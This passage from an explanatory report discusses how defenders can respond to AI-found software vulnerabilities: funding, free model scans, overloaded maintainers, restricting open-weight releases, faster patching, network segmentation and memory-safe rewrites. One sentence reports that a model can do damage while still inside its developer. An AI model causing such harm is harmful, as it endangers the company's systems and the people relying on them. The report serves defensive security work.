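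A delay therefore helps only if defenders use it to make repairs. Companies have put money into this. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered defenders $1 billion in AI credits. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. It also acknowledged that Project Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk enough.

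More scanning also means more reports for already overloaded maintainers. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* names curl among the projects that closed a programme for receiving such reports. Grants for repair work address this overload more directly than free scans do. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces grants for patching widely used projects and making them resistant to whole classes of attack.

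Restriction also has to come before release, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. An American rule doesn't bind a Chinese developer. As Hugging Face found, a model can also do damage while it is still inside the company that made it.

### Measures that pay either way

Faster patching protects against both a beginner with a downloaded exploit and a skilled AI system that builds one from the patch. It does nothing against a flaw that nobody has reported, but taking a service off the public internet keeps outsiders from reaching such a flaw. Dividing a network into separate parts limits the damage after any kind of break-in. A second login step makes the passwords an intruder finds inside less useful, though it won't stop an exploit.

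Software makers can remove some flaws before anyone has to patch them. Verizon found that 89% of organisations had listed flaws caused by mistakes in handling memory, a problem programmers have understood for at least 30 years. Newer programming languages prevent most of these mistakes. Rewriting old software in them used to cost too much for most projects, but coding agents are now lowering that cost. Rewriting would remove flaws that attackers already use and others that neither people nor models have found.

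Patching the flaws attackers are using is a smaller job than it looks from the totals. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's exploited list to fix in 2025, about one every three weeks, though each might affect many machines.
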